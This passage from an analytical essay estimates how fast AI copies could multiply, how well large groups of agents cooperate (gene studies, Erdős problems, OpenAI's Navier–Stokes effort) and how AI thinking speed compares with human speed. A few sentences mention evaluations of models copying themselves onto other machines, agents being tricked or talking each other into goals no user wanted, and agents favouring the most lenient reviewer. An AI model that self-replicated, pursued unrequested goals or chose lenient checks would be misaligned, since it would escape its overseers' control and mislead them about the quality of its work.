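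MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a less convincing, theoretical reason to expect the tenfold gain. They estimate that effective training compute, which combines physical computing with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they say that doubling it very roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of given ability. But in a footnote they derive a weaker relation for language models. If a developer shrinks a model by some factor and shrinks its training data in proportion, the compute needed for training falls by the square of that factor. Doubling the efficiency of running a model would then take a fourfold gain in effective training compute. By this rule, tenfold growth in effective training compute would reduce the compute needed for inference by a factor of only about 3.2, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

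They compare the 25-fold figure with human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, and conclude that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster. One objection is that the comparison credits the AIs with better software and more computing but counts human researchers as if their tools never improved, even though faster computers and AI itself help people do more. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but the underlying difference remains, because a developer can turn new hardware directly into more AI researchers, while a better tool only helps the human researchers who already exist.

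Suppose that a population starts at 7 million and multiplies by *g* each year. The number of years it takes to reach one billion is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1000/7)}{\ln g}$$

The formula gives about 1.5 years at a 25-fold growth rate and 3.6 years at a fourfold rate, which is how fast OpenAI's total computing grew in 2024 and 2025. It gives very different times for human growth rates.

| Population | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time from 7 million to 1 billion |
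|---|---|---|---|
| Prehistoric foragers, long-run average | About 0.04% | 1,700 years | 12,000 years |
| World population today | About 0.85% | 82 years | 590 years |
| World population at its 1960s peak | About 2.2% | 32 years | 230 years |
| AI at fourfold growth | 300% | 6 months | 3.6 years |
| AI at 25-fold growth | 2,400% | 2.6 months | 1.5 years |

The human population grew from a few million around the beginning of farming to a billion by about 1800. An AI population could grow as much within one term of a government. But a billion digital workers would be equivalent to a billion people only if AI could fully substitute for human workers, which it can't yet do. A hundred times as many copies also wouldn't necessarily get a hundred times as much done.

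A developer can use an efficiency gain either to run more copies of a model at the old level of ability or to run a better model. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people mostly use models close to the frontier. They therefore consider 25-fold an underestimate of growth in AI's total research effort, since fewer but more capable researchers may achieve more. The figure is probably too high as an estimate of growth in the number of copies of the best model.

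### Prices and tokens per task

Zhu offers more recent evidence on whether inference still gets ten times cheaper each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and used 4,605 benchmark scores to place models on a common scale of capability. The price index comes from a regression of this form:

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t + \varepsilon$$

Here *p* is a model's price per token, *θ* is its capability, *δ<sub>t</sub>* is a separate term for each month, and *ε* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient *β* shows how much price rises with capability. Changes in *δ<sub>t</sub>* show how the price of a given capability level moved over time.

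From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and two months, February and September 2025, account for half of it. In the first seven months of 2026, the index did not fall.

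The size of the fall depends on which benchmarks go into the capability scale. Zhu flagged six of them for possible contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated fall is about 29% a year, and the uncertainty interval includes zero.

If the price of tokens of a given quality falls 40% a year, the same money buys about 1.7 times as many each year. Combined with 2.5-fold annual growth in hardware, this would make the AI population grow about fourfold a year. This does not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, because they compared an old model with a much cheaper one that outperformed it, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The cheapest adequate model is the better guide for counting copies at a fixed level of ability. Zhu cites a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI that the lowest price for a given level of performance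 has fallen about 13-fold each year since 2023.

Even so, Zhu's own data on cheap models show a slower decline. The lowest price per token among models more capable than the median model of January 2025 fell by about 37% a year. Posted prices may also be a poor measure of cost when chips are scarce. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, which could have kept token prices up while models became more efficient.

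The price per token is a poor guide to the number of workers if newer models use more tokens for each task. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew an early result because the data were consistent with either a rise or a fall. The token counts were all measured in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months too. The series also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI used to trace the lowest cost in its estimate.

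Heavier thinking per task could make the first expert-level AIs scarce. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He wrote it when OpenAI's o3 was new and had just shown that a model could do better on hard problems by generating much more text before answering. Suppose the first AI to match top human experts does so only with a great deal of such reasoning, and costs ten times as much as an expert who earns $300 an hour. Greenblatt assumes that a leading company will be able to spend $15 million an hour on computing after three years, and that an AI works four times as many hours as a person. The number of expert equivalents is then

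$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000}{300 \times 10} \times 4 = 20{,}000$$

Estimates like Karnofsky's, which assume a cheap model, are thousands of times higher. Greenblatt assumed that spending would triple each year from $5 billion in 2024, reaching $15 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026. This assumption has held up well so far. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its commitment for 2026 is also close to Greenblatt's figure. The tenfold cost, however, is only an illustration. For software tasks that GPT-5 could do, Epoch AI estimated that the model cost $1 to $10 for work that would take an engineer about an hour, at $50 to $100 in pay.

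Greenblatt does not expect the scarcity to last. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, going from 20,000 expert equivalents to a million would take a year. In a later comment he says three months or less is plausible. That would require much faster progress, which would presumably come from the AIs speeding up the research. By the time expert-level copies became plentiful, the developer might also be able to run a few far more capable AIs.

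### The supply of chips

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers complaining in 2026 about limits on their use of AI models. Epoch AI's figures suggest that demand is outgrowing capacity. The number of tokens that people and companies use has grown about tenfold a year, while the capacity to generate them from a fixed model has grown only 3.4-fold. More efficient models can close part of the gap. When demand still exceeds capacity, prices rise or users switch to smaller models.

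So far, the leading companies have partly escaped this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world's AI computing power and kept quadrupling theirs while the total tripled each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their computing power could not grow much faster than the world's total. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

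The 3.6 years in the example of fourfold growth barely fit inside this period. Growth would have to stay that fast until about 2029, and the hardware would have to be used for inference rather than for training new models.

### Copies at work in 2026

One of the few published counts of AIs doing useful work, as opposed to estimates of capacity, comes from Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If nearly all of those decisions came from this platform, each running agent averaged about 45 an hour.

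Thirty thousand agents running day and night work as many hours as 90,000 people on eight-hour days. They may not have done as much work as 90,000 engineers, because several agents may work on parts of one task and some of their work fails. The count excludes every copy of Claude that was serving customers, so it is a small part of the company's AI population. Still, this one platform was running three times as many agents as all the leading AI companies had human staff in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough estimate.

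For the most part, people still decide how many copies run and where. The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluates whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

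## What many copies can do together

Much of the power humans have over chimpanzees comes from what large numbers of people do together. A developer can assemble a large group of AI copies quickly, but a group is not always much better than a single copy. Copies can divide a job, all try the same job in the hope that one succeeds, or each give a judgement for someone to combine. How much another copy adds depends heavily on which of these they are doing.

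### Dividing a job

Sotala takes the limit on dividing work from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer engineering. If *n* workers can share a fraction *f* of a job, and one worker has to do the rest alone, the group finishes faster than a single worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/n}$$

If workers can share 95% of a job, a hundred of them finish about 17 times as fast as one, but ten thousand finish only about 20 times as fast, because the other 5% takes as long as before. Sotala adds that problems often grow with the amount of data, and that the growth is in the part workers can share. A bigger group can then do a bigger job in the same time, even if it can't finish the original job much sooner.

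A study of mouse brain cells that OpenAI announced in October 2026 was nearly ideal for dividing among many agents. The data recorded how cells responded when researchers disrupted different genes. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, thousands of agents each took one genetic change, examined the cells' response and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. They finished in 32 minutes. The researchers estimated that going through the same material by hand, one change at a time, could take months to a year.

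Most of that gain could come from the number of agents alone. If there were 3,000 agents, for example, they worked up to 1,600 hours in total, which is most of a person's working year.

The researchers also gave the largest workload to a single agent, which cited 11 references, compared with more than 700 for the group. Experts who compared reports without knowing their origin preferred the group's reports 75% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from the extra computing that thousands of agents use rather than from how they split the work. The experts were also judging reports whose findings had not been confirmed. For example, one report linked cholesterol production to DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare disease that can cause Parkinson-like symptoms, but scientists still have to test the connection.

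Most jobs don't split so neatly. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes Kimi K2.5, for which Moonshot trained a coordinating agent to create sub-agents and assign them work. Moonshot reports that this cut waiting time by a factor of 4.5. If sub-agents were plentiful, that speedup implies, by Amdahl's law, that they could share only about 78% of the work.

A group of AI agents can do worse than a single agent on some tasks. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared five ways of organising agents, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on tasks such as web browsing and financial analysis. Groups did much better than a single agent on tasks with separable parts. They often gained little or did worse on tasks where each step depended on the one before. *Stop Blindly Building AI Swarms*, a blog post on scaling laws for agents, gives one likely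 reason: agents that use half their tokens to talk to each other have fewer left for the problem. It also reports that adding agents brings little benefit, or does harm, once a single agent gets more than about 45% of tasks right. That threshold may not hold for newer models that developers train to work in groups.

### Trying many times

If one copy solves a problem with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

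$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, 50 independent attempts give a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Repetition could therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds, provided a *verifier* (a person, program or test that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one) picks out the success.

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Verifiers in most other fields make mistakes. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and 10% of attempts are correct, then only about 53% of the answers it accepts will be correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise that share.

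The formula also assumes that *p* is the same on every problem. A model with a 10% success rate might instead always solve the same one problem in ten and never solve the others, in which case 50 attempts are no better than one. Real models fall in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six, and together they solved eight. If the runs had been independent and all the problems equally hard, together they would have solved about eleven. The correlation between the runs' results is about 0.62, where 0 means independence and 1 means that both runs solved exactly the same problems.

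A later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), collected 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose problems that were difficult and interesting, and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI had one attempt per problem to write a proof or disproof in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

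Having to use Lean probably lowers these scores. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof for another Erdős problem. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a derivation of a known result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra on the same problems more times, often with more money per attempt.

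| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None |

Of 192 attempts, 14 succeeded, or about 7%. Astra solved five problems, but would have solved about a dozen if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The successes were concentrated on problems that suited the model. Repetition clearly helped on problems 548 and 571, where a single attempt would probably have failed.

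The 56 unsolved problems had only two to five attempts each, so the data are consistent with an average success rate anywhere from zero to about 1.7%. At 1.7%, at least one of 50 attempts on a problem would succeed more than half the time.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 spent on the original run, and raised the number of solved problems from two to five. That increase overstates what repetition achieved, because Astra had already disproved problem 1, a conjecture from 1931, in the original run. That solution cost more than $300 and did not count. On the other hand, some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again.

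The repeated successes did not all use different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged the two disproofs of problem 1 to be essentially the same. The six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also used three.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. At least five of the 17 must be problems that Astra had failed to solve on every attempt. Repeated failure by one model is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot solve a problem. Trying a different model or method can help more than further attempts with the old one.

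### Combining judgements

For many questions there is no verifier, and the best a developer can do is ask several copies and combine their answers. If their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel. If the errors correlate, *n* copies are only as good as a smaller number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The effective number of independent judges cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand copies count as 3.3 independent judges, and a million count as hardly any more. Human experts also have correlated errors, since they read the same textbooks, but copies of a model share everything training put into their weights.

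The 0.3 is only an illustration. The 0.62 from GPT-5 Pro was measured, but it is probably higher than the correlation between errors of judgement, because it partly reflects some problems being easier than others for anyone. If errors of judgement were correlated at 0.62, any number of copies would count for fewer than two independent ones.

In an experiment on alphaXiv, a website for discussing scientific preprints, 35 human laboratories supplied topics, hardware and budgets to 936 AI agents for 12 weeks. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly experiments on small language models. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages and founded a journal in which agents reviewed each other's papers. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes the preprint on the experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists*, by Rehaan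 Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and others.

The journal's 1,408 reviews cost less than four cents each, so adding reviewers was almost free, but it did not make the reviews reliable. Reviewers that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections were very weak evidence of whether a draft was sound. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and had the same blind spots, which adding more of these agents would not remove.

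Checking worked much better when agents ran the code. A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. The main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 cases where the criticism was major, and in 24 of the 120 where it was minor. Running the code is close to having a verifier, so one agent that does it can be more useful than a hundred that only read.

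Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and about 0.4 points lower for novelty. These scores are weak evidence because the judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the researchers tested in the same experiment failed a simple check involving scrambled words. The agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

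A second comparison showed a much wider gap in originality. It compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences, all on continual learning, the problem of getting a model to keep improving after training. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Conferences select for these qualities, which favours the humans, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

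Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the preprint had not been peer reviewed. The experiment also covered only research that agents can do on a computer, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

Good reviews are also of little use if the agent in charge doesn't act on them. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a trial in which agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They ran hundreds of experiments and put their drafts through several AI reviewing tools. The tools identified many of the problems that human experts later raised, but the agents gave most weight to the most lenient tool and continued in unpromising directions. The researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. Neither agent had spent half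 of its $3,000, so lack of money didn't prevent more attempts.

### Faster work or harder problems

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mainly increases speed. A larger group gets through many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Naam finds that forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement assume far larger gains from added agents than experiments on groups of agents show. He also cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. He thinks it unlikely that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, though he grants that the data are sparse.

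Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related criticism of economic models of research. These models account for ideas becoming harder to find as a field advances, but they assume a field can use any amount of research effort at once. How quickly AI accelerates research depends partly on whether technology also makes it easier for large numbers of researchers to work in parallel.

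The gene study and the Erdős results fit Naam's view fairly well. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) present a less favourable case for him in *AutoScientists*. They built teams of agents that organise themselves to run long series of experiments. Scripps AI Enablement reports that on one task a team started from an already strong solution and found 7 improvements in 93 experiments, while an earlier automated system, Autoresearch, found none in 100. The team ran slightly fewer experiments, so its advantage must have come from choosing better ones or from luck. The improvement was small, from 0.9777 to 0.9730 on a measure where lower is better.

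The most serious challenge to Naam is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that such a breakdown can occur when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, a version of the problem that the prize rules allow.

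On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents found a solution to an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used its coding agent Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

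GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's own model translated the proof, but Lean's checker tests whether each step follows, so people mainly need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the official problem. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reported in September that Lean had confirmed the proof but that mathematicians had not finished with the 166-page paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as resolved.

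Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the effort in the millions of dollars. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

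Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours do as many hours of work as one agent running without a break for a century. The true figure is lower if the group took time to reach full size, but it would still be decades. A group that finishes in four days makes a problem that would take one agent decades solvable in practice, even if the group's only advantage is speed. Naam's distinction matters less for problems like this, which can be solved by a large amount of searching.

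It is unclear whether Navier–Stokes was such a problem, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The agents ran on a new model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra, and the company replaced it with a further-trained version during the work. People also chose where to send agents and which ideas to pass on. The easier problem took about 5,000 hours of agent time, less than 1% of the later maximum, which suggests that the model accounted for much of the success. To find out how much the number of agents mattered, someone would have to give the same model the same problem with 100 agents, or with one.

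A success rate also can't be calculated from the announced successes alone. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra in August, the researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that Astra had failed on other major problems. The company did not disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Credit is also disputed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours about work by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem. It says its agents did not see the pair's work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

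Naam's argument is strongest when a fixed model faces a problem that depends on an idea it is very unlikely to produce. The argument is weaker when a problem has many separate parts, or when a model has a small but real chance of success and a reliable verifier. The Erdős results include both kinds of problem, and telling some of them apart took several attempts.

### Shared aims and shared mistakes

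Sotala expected copies to cooperate better than people do. Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Sotala noted that each member of a large human group contributes little to a common goal, so members are tempted to let others do the work. Designers could build minds without self-interest and give every copy the same goals, so the group would not need to prevent cheating. A copy might even accept its own deletion if others survived to finish the job.

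Copies should also understand one another more easily than people do. People often attach different meanings to the same words, and Sotala argues that minds with very similar concepts would misunderstand each other less. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* similarly argues that models with identical weights can understand what any other copy has written. A commenter there objects that a person may not understand in the morning the code they wrote the night before. Copies that have done different work similarly lack each other's context.

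METR reported in August 2026 that a large group of AI agents had cooperated without anyone telling them to. Identical weights alone do not seem to produce such cooperation. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, Brown says that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. He called cooperation very difficult to train. In June 2025 he had compared AIs to cavemen, because they worked alone and earlier attempts to make them cooperate had not gone well. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) had predicted that joint training would replace the elaborate written instructions that most groups of agents then relied on to coordinate.

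The Navier–Stokes agents did not need to communicate much. They sent 2.7 million messages while producing 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, which is about the length of a short novel.

Two copies of the same model can also have opposing aims if they work for different people, such as a buyer and a seller negotiating with each other. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* points out that instructions may conflict when several users direct one group of agents. Sotala's argument therefore applies best to copies that a single developer or customer directs.

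Because copies are similar, they can also all fail at once. A misleading document that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, and if every copy trusts the rest, a mistake can spread through the group unchallenged. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that people who expect interacting agents to form a collective superintelligence forget that groups can also make their members more foolish. Understanding AI adds that agents trained to cooperate might be tricked by hostile agents on the open internet, or might talk each other into goals no user wanted.

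The alphaXiv researchers found a mild form of this in controlled trials. When agents could see each other's scores, they crowded around an early leader instead of exploring alternatives. Keeping groups apart for a while should reduce the problem. OpenAI did something similar on Navier–Stokes when it let groups pursue different approaches before sharing their best ideas.

Keeping copies separate cannot remove a blind spot in the weights they share. To address that, a developer has to use models that learned from different data or in different ways. A mixed group should make fewer of the same errors, but its members would also understand each other less well and be less likely to share goals.

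## Thinking faster than people

Extra copies of an AI are little help with a job in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 such steps, and each step takes a minute. Ten copies would need just under 17 hours, the same as one copy, because none of them can begin a step until the previous one is done. To finish sooner, a copy has to do each step faster.

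An AI could think faster than people, an advantage Sotala calls greater serial power. A mind with twice the serial power of a human brain could think twice as many thoughts in the same time. Even a mind that is 10% faster would gain more than a month of thinking over a year. Sotala expects the advantage to matter most in urgent decisions.

### Why the human brain did not get faster

Humans did not gain power over chimpanzees by thinking faster. Brains have grown enormously in some mammal lineages without changing pace much. Hari and Parkkonen (2015), in *The brain timewise*, report that brain rhythms keep similar frequencies across mammals whose brains differ in volume by a factor of 17,000. Breathing and heart rate, by contrast, slow down as animals get bigger. One exception among brain rhythms is found in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. According to *A learning-evoked slow-oscillatory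 architecture paces population activity for offline reactivation*, this rhythm runs at about 5 to 12 cycles a second in mice and rats but 3 to 7 in primates.

A bigger brain needs faster wiring to keep the same pace, because its signals have further to travel. They run along *axons*, the long fibres of neurons. In an axon with an insulating sheath, speed rises in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes a fibre twice as thick, which fills four times as much space. Hari and Parkkonen note that thickening every axon would make the brain too big for birth.

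Large brains have a small number of thick axons. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as thick in large brains as in small ones, and that the thickest ones found were 9 micrometres in a human and 6.5 in a macaque. These few thick axons let the fastest signals travel between the two halves of the brain in under 5 milliseconds in all mammals, while the slowest in humans take about 300 milliseconds. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* argues that thicker axons do not fully make up for the longer distances. Both claims can be true if thicker axons make up for the distance only for the fastest signals.

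Muscles may also have kept the brain's speed steady. *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (Itoh, Konoike and colleagues, 2022) studied hearing rather than movement, but *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the body determines the brain's timing. The proteins that contract muscles are much the same in all mammals, so commands to the muscles have to arrive within similar times. A brain that ran ten times faster would have been of limited use to an ape if its arms moved no faster.

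Some human processing seems slower than a chimpanzee's. Itoh and colleagues compared scalp recordings from 18 people, one chimpanzee, seven rhesus monkeys and four marmosets as they listened to sounds. A brain response linked to detecting the start of a sound peaked after about 40 milliseconds in marmosets, 50 in rhesus monkeys, 60 in the chimpanzee and 100 in humans. Longer nerve pathways could not explain the human delay, so cortical processing must have taken the extra time. They suggest that processing takes longer with more neurons, and that a longer time window helped people analyse speech.

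One chimpanzee is very weak evidence, and a response to sounds that require no action is a poor measure of how quickly an animal thinks. Still, the results don't suggest that humans think faster than chimpanzees. An AI that thinks faster than people would have an advantage over them that humans never had over chimpanzees.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A *bit* is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. This calculation counts only what affects the text, so it leaves out how hard the typist strikes each key.

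Slow fingers don't seem to be the main reason people process information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits of information, in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Solving the cube took about seven more seconds, so studying it took nearly as long as turning it.

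The estimate is rough. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. That tenfold range matters a good deal when estimating how much faster an AI is than a person, though it hardly affects their main puzzle, which is why people use so little of the billion or so bits a second that reach their senses. Jiang adds that all these measurements come from people acting through their bodies on fixed tasks, so they don't show whether thought itself runs faster.

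Zheng and Meister think human thought is slow largely because people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, while the eye sends a million signals to the brain at once. A developer can get around this limit by giving each line of play to a separate copy of the AI, if the lines don't depend on one another.

A better connection between brains and computers would probably not let people catch up. Elon Musk has promoted the implants made by his company Neuralink as a way to get around slow fingers. Zheng and Meister predict that with an implant he would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would work just as well. Jiang expects real gains from software that predicts words and corrects errors, but the user still has to form and confirm each intention.

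Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at kilobits per second. They count typing at about one bit per character, and by that count a language model that writes 1,000 tokens a second (about 750 words, or 3,750 characters) already does. But their measure includes only choices that affect the outcome, and a model may discard much of what it writes while reasoning. A model that takes as long as a person to reach the same result has the same throughput on that task, however fast it writes.

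### From token speed to task speed

Comparing hardware clock rates is even less informative. A chip goes through billions of cycles a second, while a neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times a second. But GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, so the ratio of the two rates is almost useless for predicting whether the model or a person will finish a task first.

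Tokens are a better unit, but comparing tokens per second can also mislead. Epoch AI uses a figure of 380 words a minute for human thought, which is about 8 tokens a second, so a model that writes 80 tokens a second looks ten times faster. However, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a skilled person an hour, while a person thinks only about 30,000 tokens in that time.

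What matters is the *speed multiplier*, the number of times faster than a skilled person an AI finishes the same task. If the task takes a person *T* seconds, and the model needs *N* tokens at *v* tokens a second, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{Tv}{N}$$

For a one-hour task, *T* is 3,600.

| Tokens a second | Compared with human thought | Time if the task takes 100,000 tokens | Time if it takes 1 million | Speed multiplier |
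|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 times | 42 minutes | 6.9 hours | 1.4 to 0.14 |
| 80 | 10 times | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2.9 to 0.3 |
| 1,000 | About 120 times | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 36 to 3.6 |

At 80 tokens a second, the model that looked ten times faster than a person may need three and a half times as long.

The table assumes that one copy writes all the tokens in sequence. Splitting the task between copies would save time, while waiting for programs and tests to run would add time. Newer models may also need more or fewer tokens than GPT-5. On jobs that last for days, the model has a further advantage because it can work around the clock. Even with a multiplier of 1, it would finish in a third of the time needed by someone who works eight hours a day.

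OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations gives a rough idea of how fast agents ran in practice in 2026. The agents produced 130 billion tokens in about 88 hours. If 10,000 of them ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second, including time spent waiting. The average was higher if the group took a while to reach full size. A rate of 41 tokens a second is close to the top row of the table, where a copy may be no faster than a person on a one-hour software task.

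Models have a much larger lead in reading, because they can process all the tokens of an input together, but each token they write depends on the ones before it. In Epoch AI's idealised model of a rack of Nvidia chips, a single request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output takes about 0.87 seconds. The input is about 6,000 words, which a person would take between 11 and 18 minutes to read at the rates Zheng and Meister list. Real racks are slower, but the gap would remain even after a large correction for this.

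### Fewer copies, each of them faster

A copy also runs more slowly when more copies share its hardware. Each fetch of the model's weights from memory serves all the copies on the same chips, but the chips must also fetch the record of every copy's conversation, which takes longer with more copies.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works through an example with chips that he expected an AI company to have in 2027. His forecast belongs to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast during that year. Each hypothetical chip can fetch 720 terabytes a second. The model's weights take up 5 terabytes, and the record of an average conversation takes up 0.025. If *k* chips share one set of weights and serve *B* conversations, each conversation gets roughly this many tokens a second:

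$$v = \frac{720k}{5 + 0.025B}$$

Dean then compares two ways of using 1,000 chips.

| Chips per set of weights | Conversations per set | Copies in total | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces total output by about 93%. That could be worthwhile for one urgent problem whose steps depend on one another, but it would be wasteful for thousands of separate tasks. The 30-fold speedup also assumes that the ten chips lose no time passing data to each other.

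Chips with faster memory make this trade-off less severe. Dean puts the memory speed of Cerebras's WSE-3 at 21,000 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.6 for an Nvidia H100. But a WSE-3 holds only 44 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights would nearly fill twelve, and Dean puts the cost of each chip at $2 million to $3 million.

### Forecasts of much faster AI

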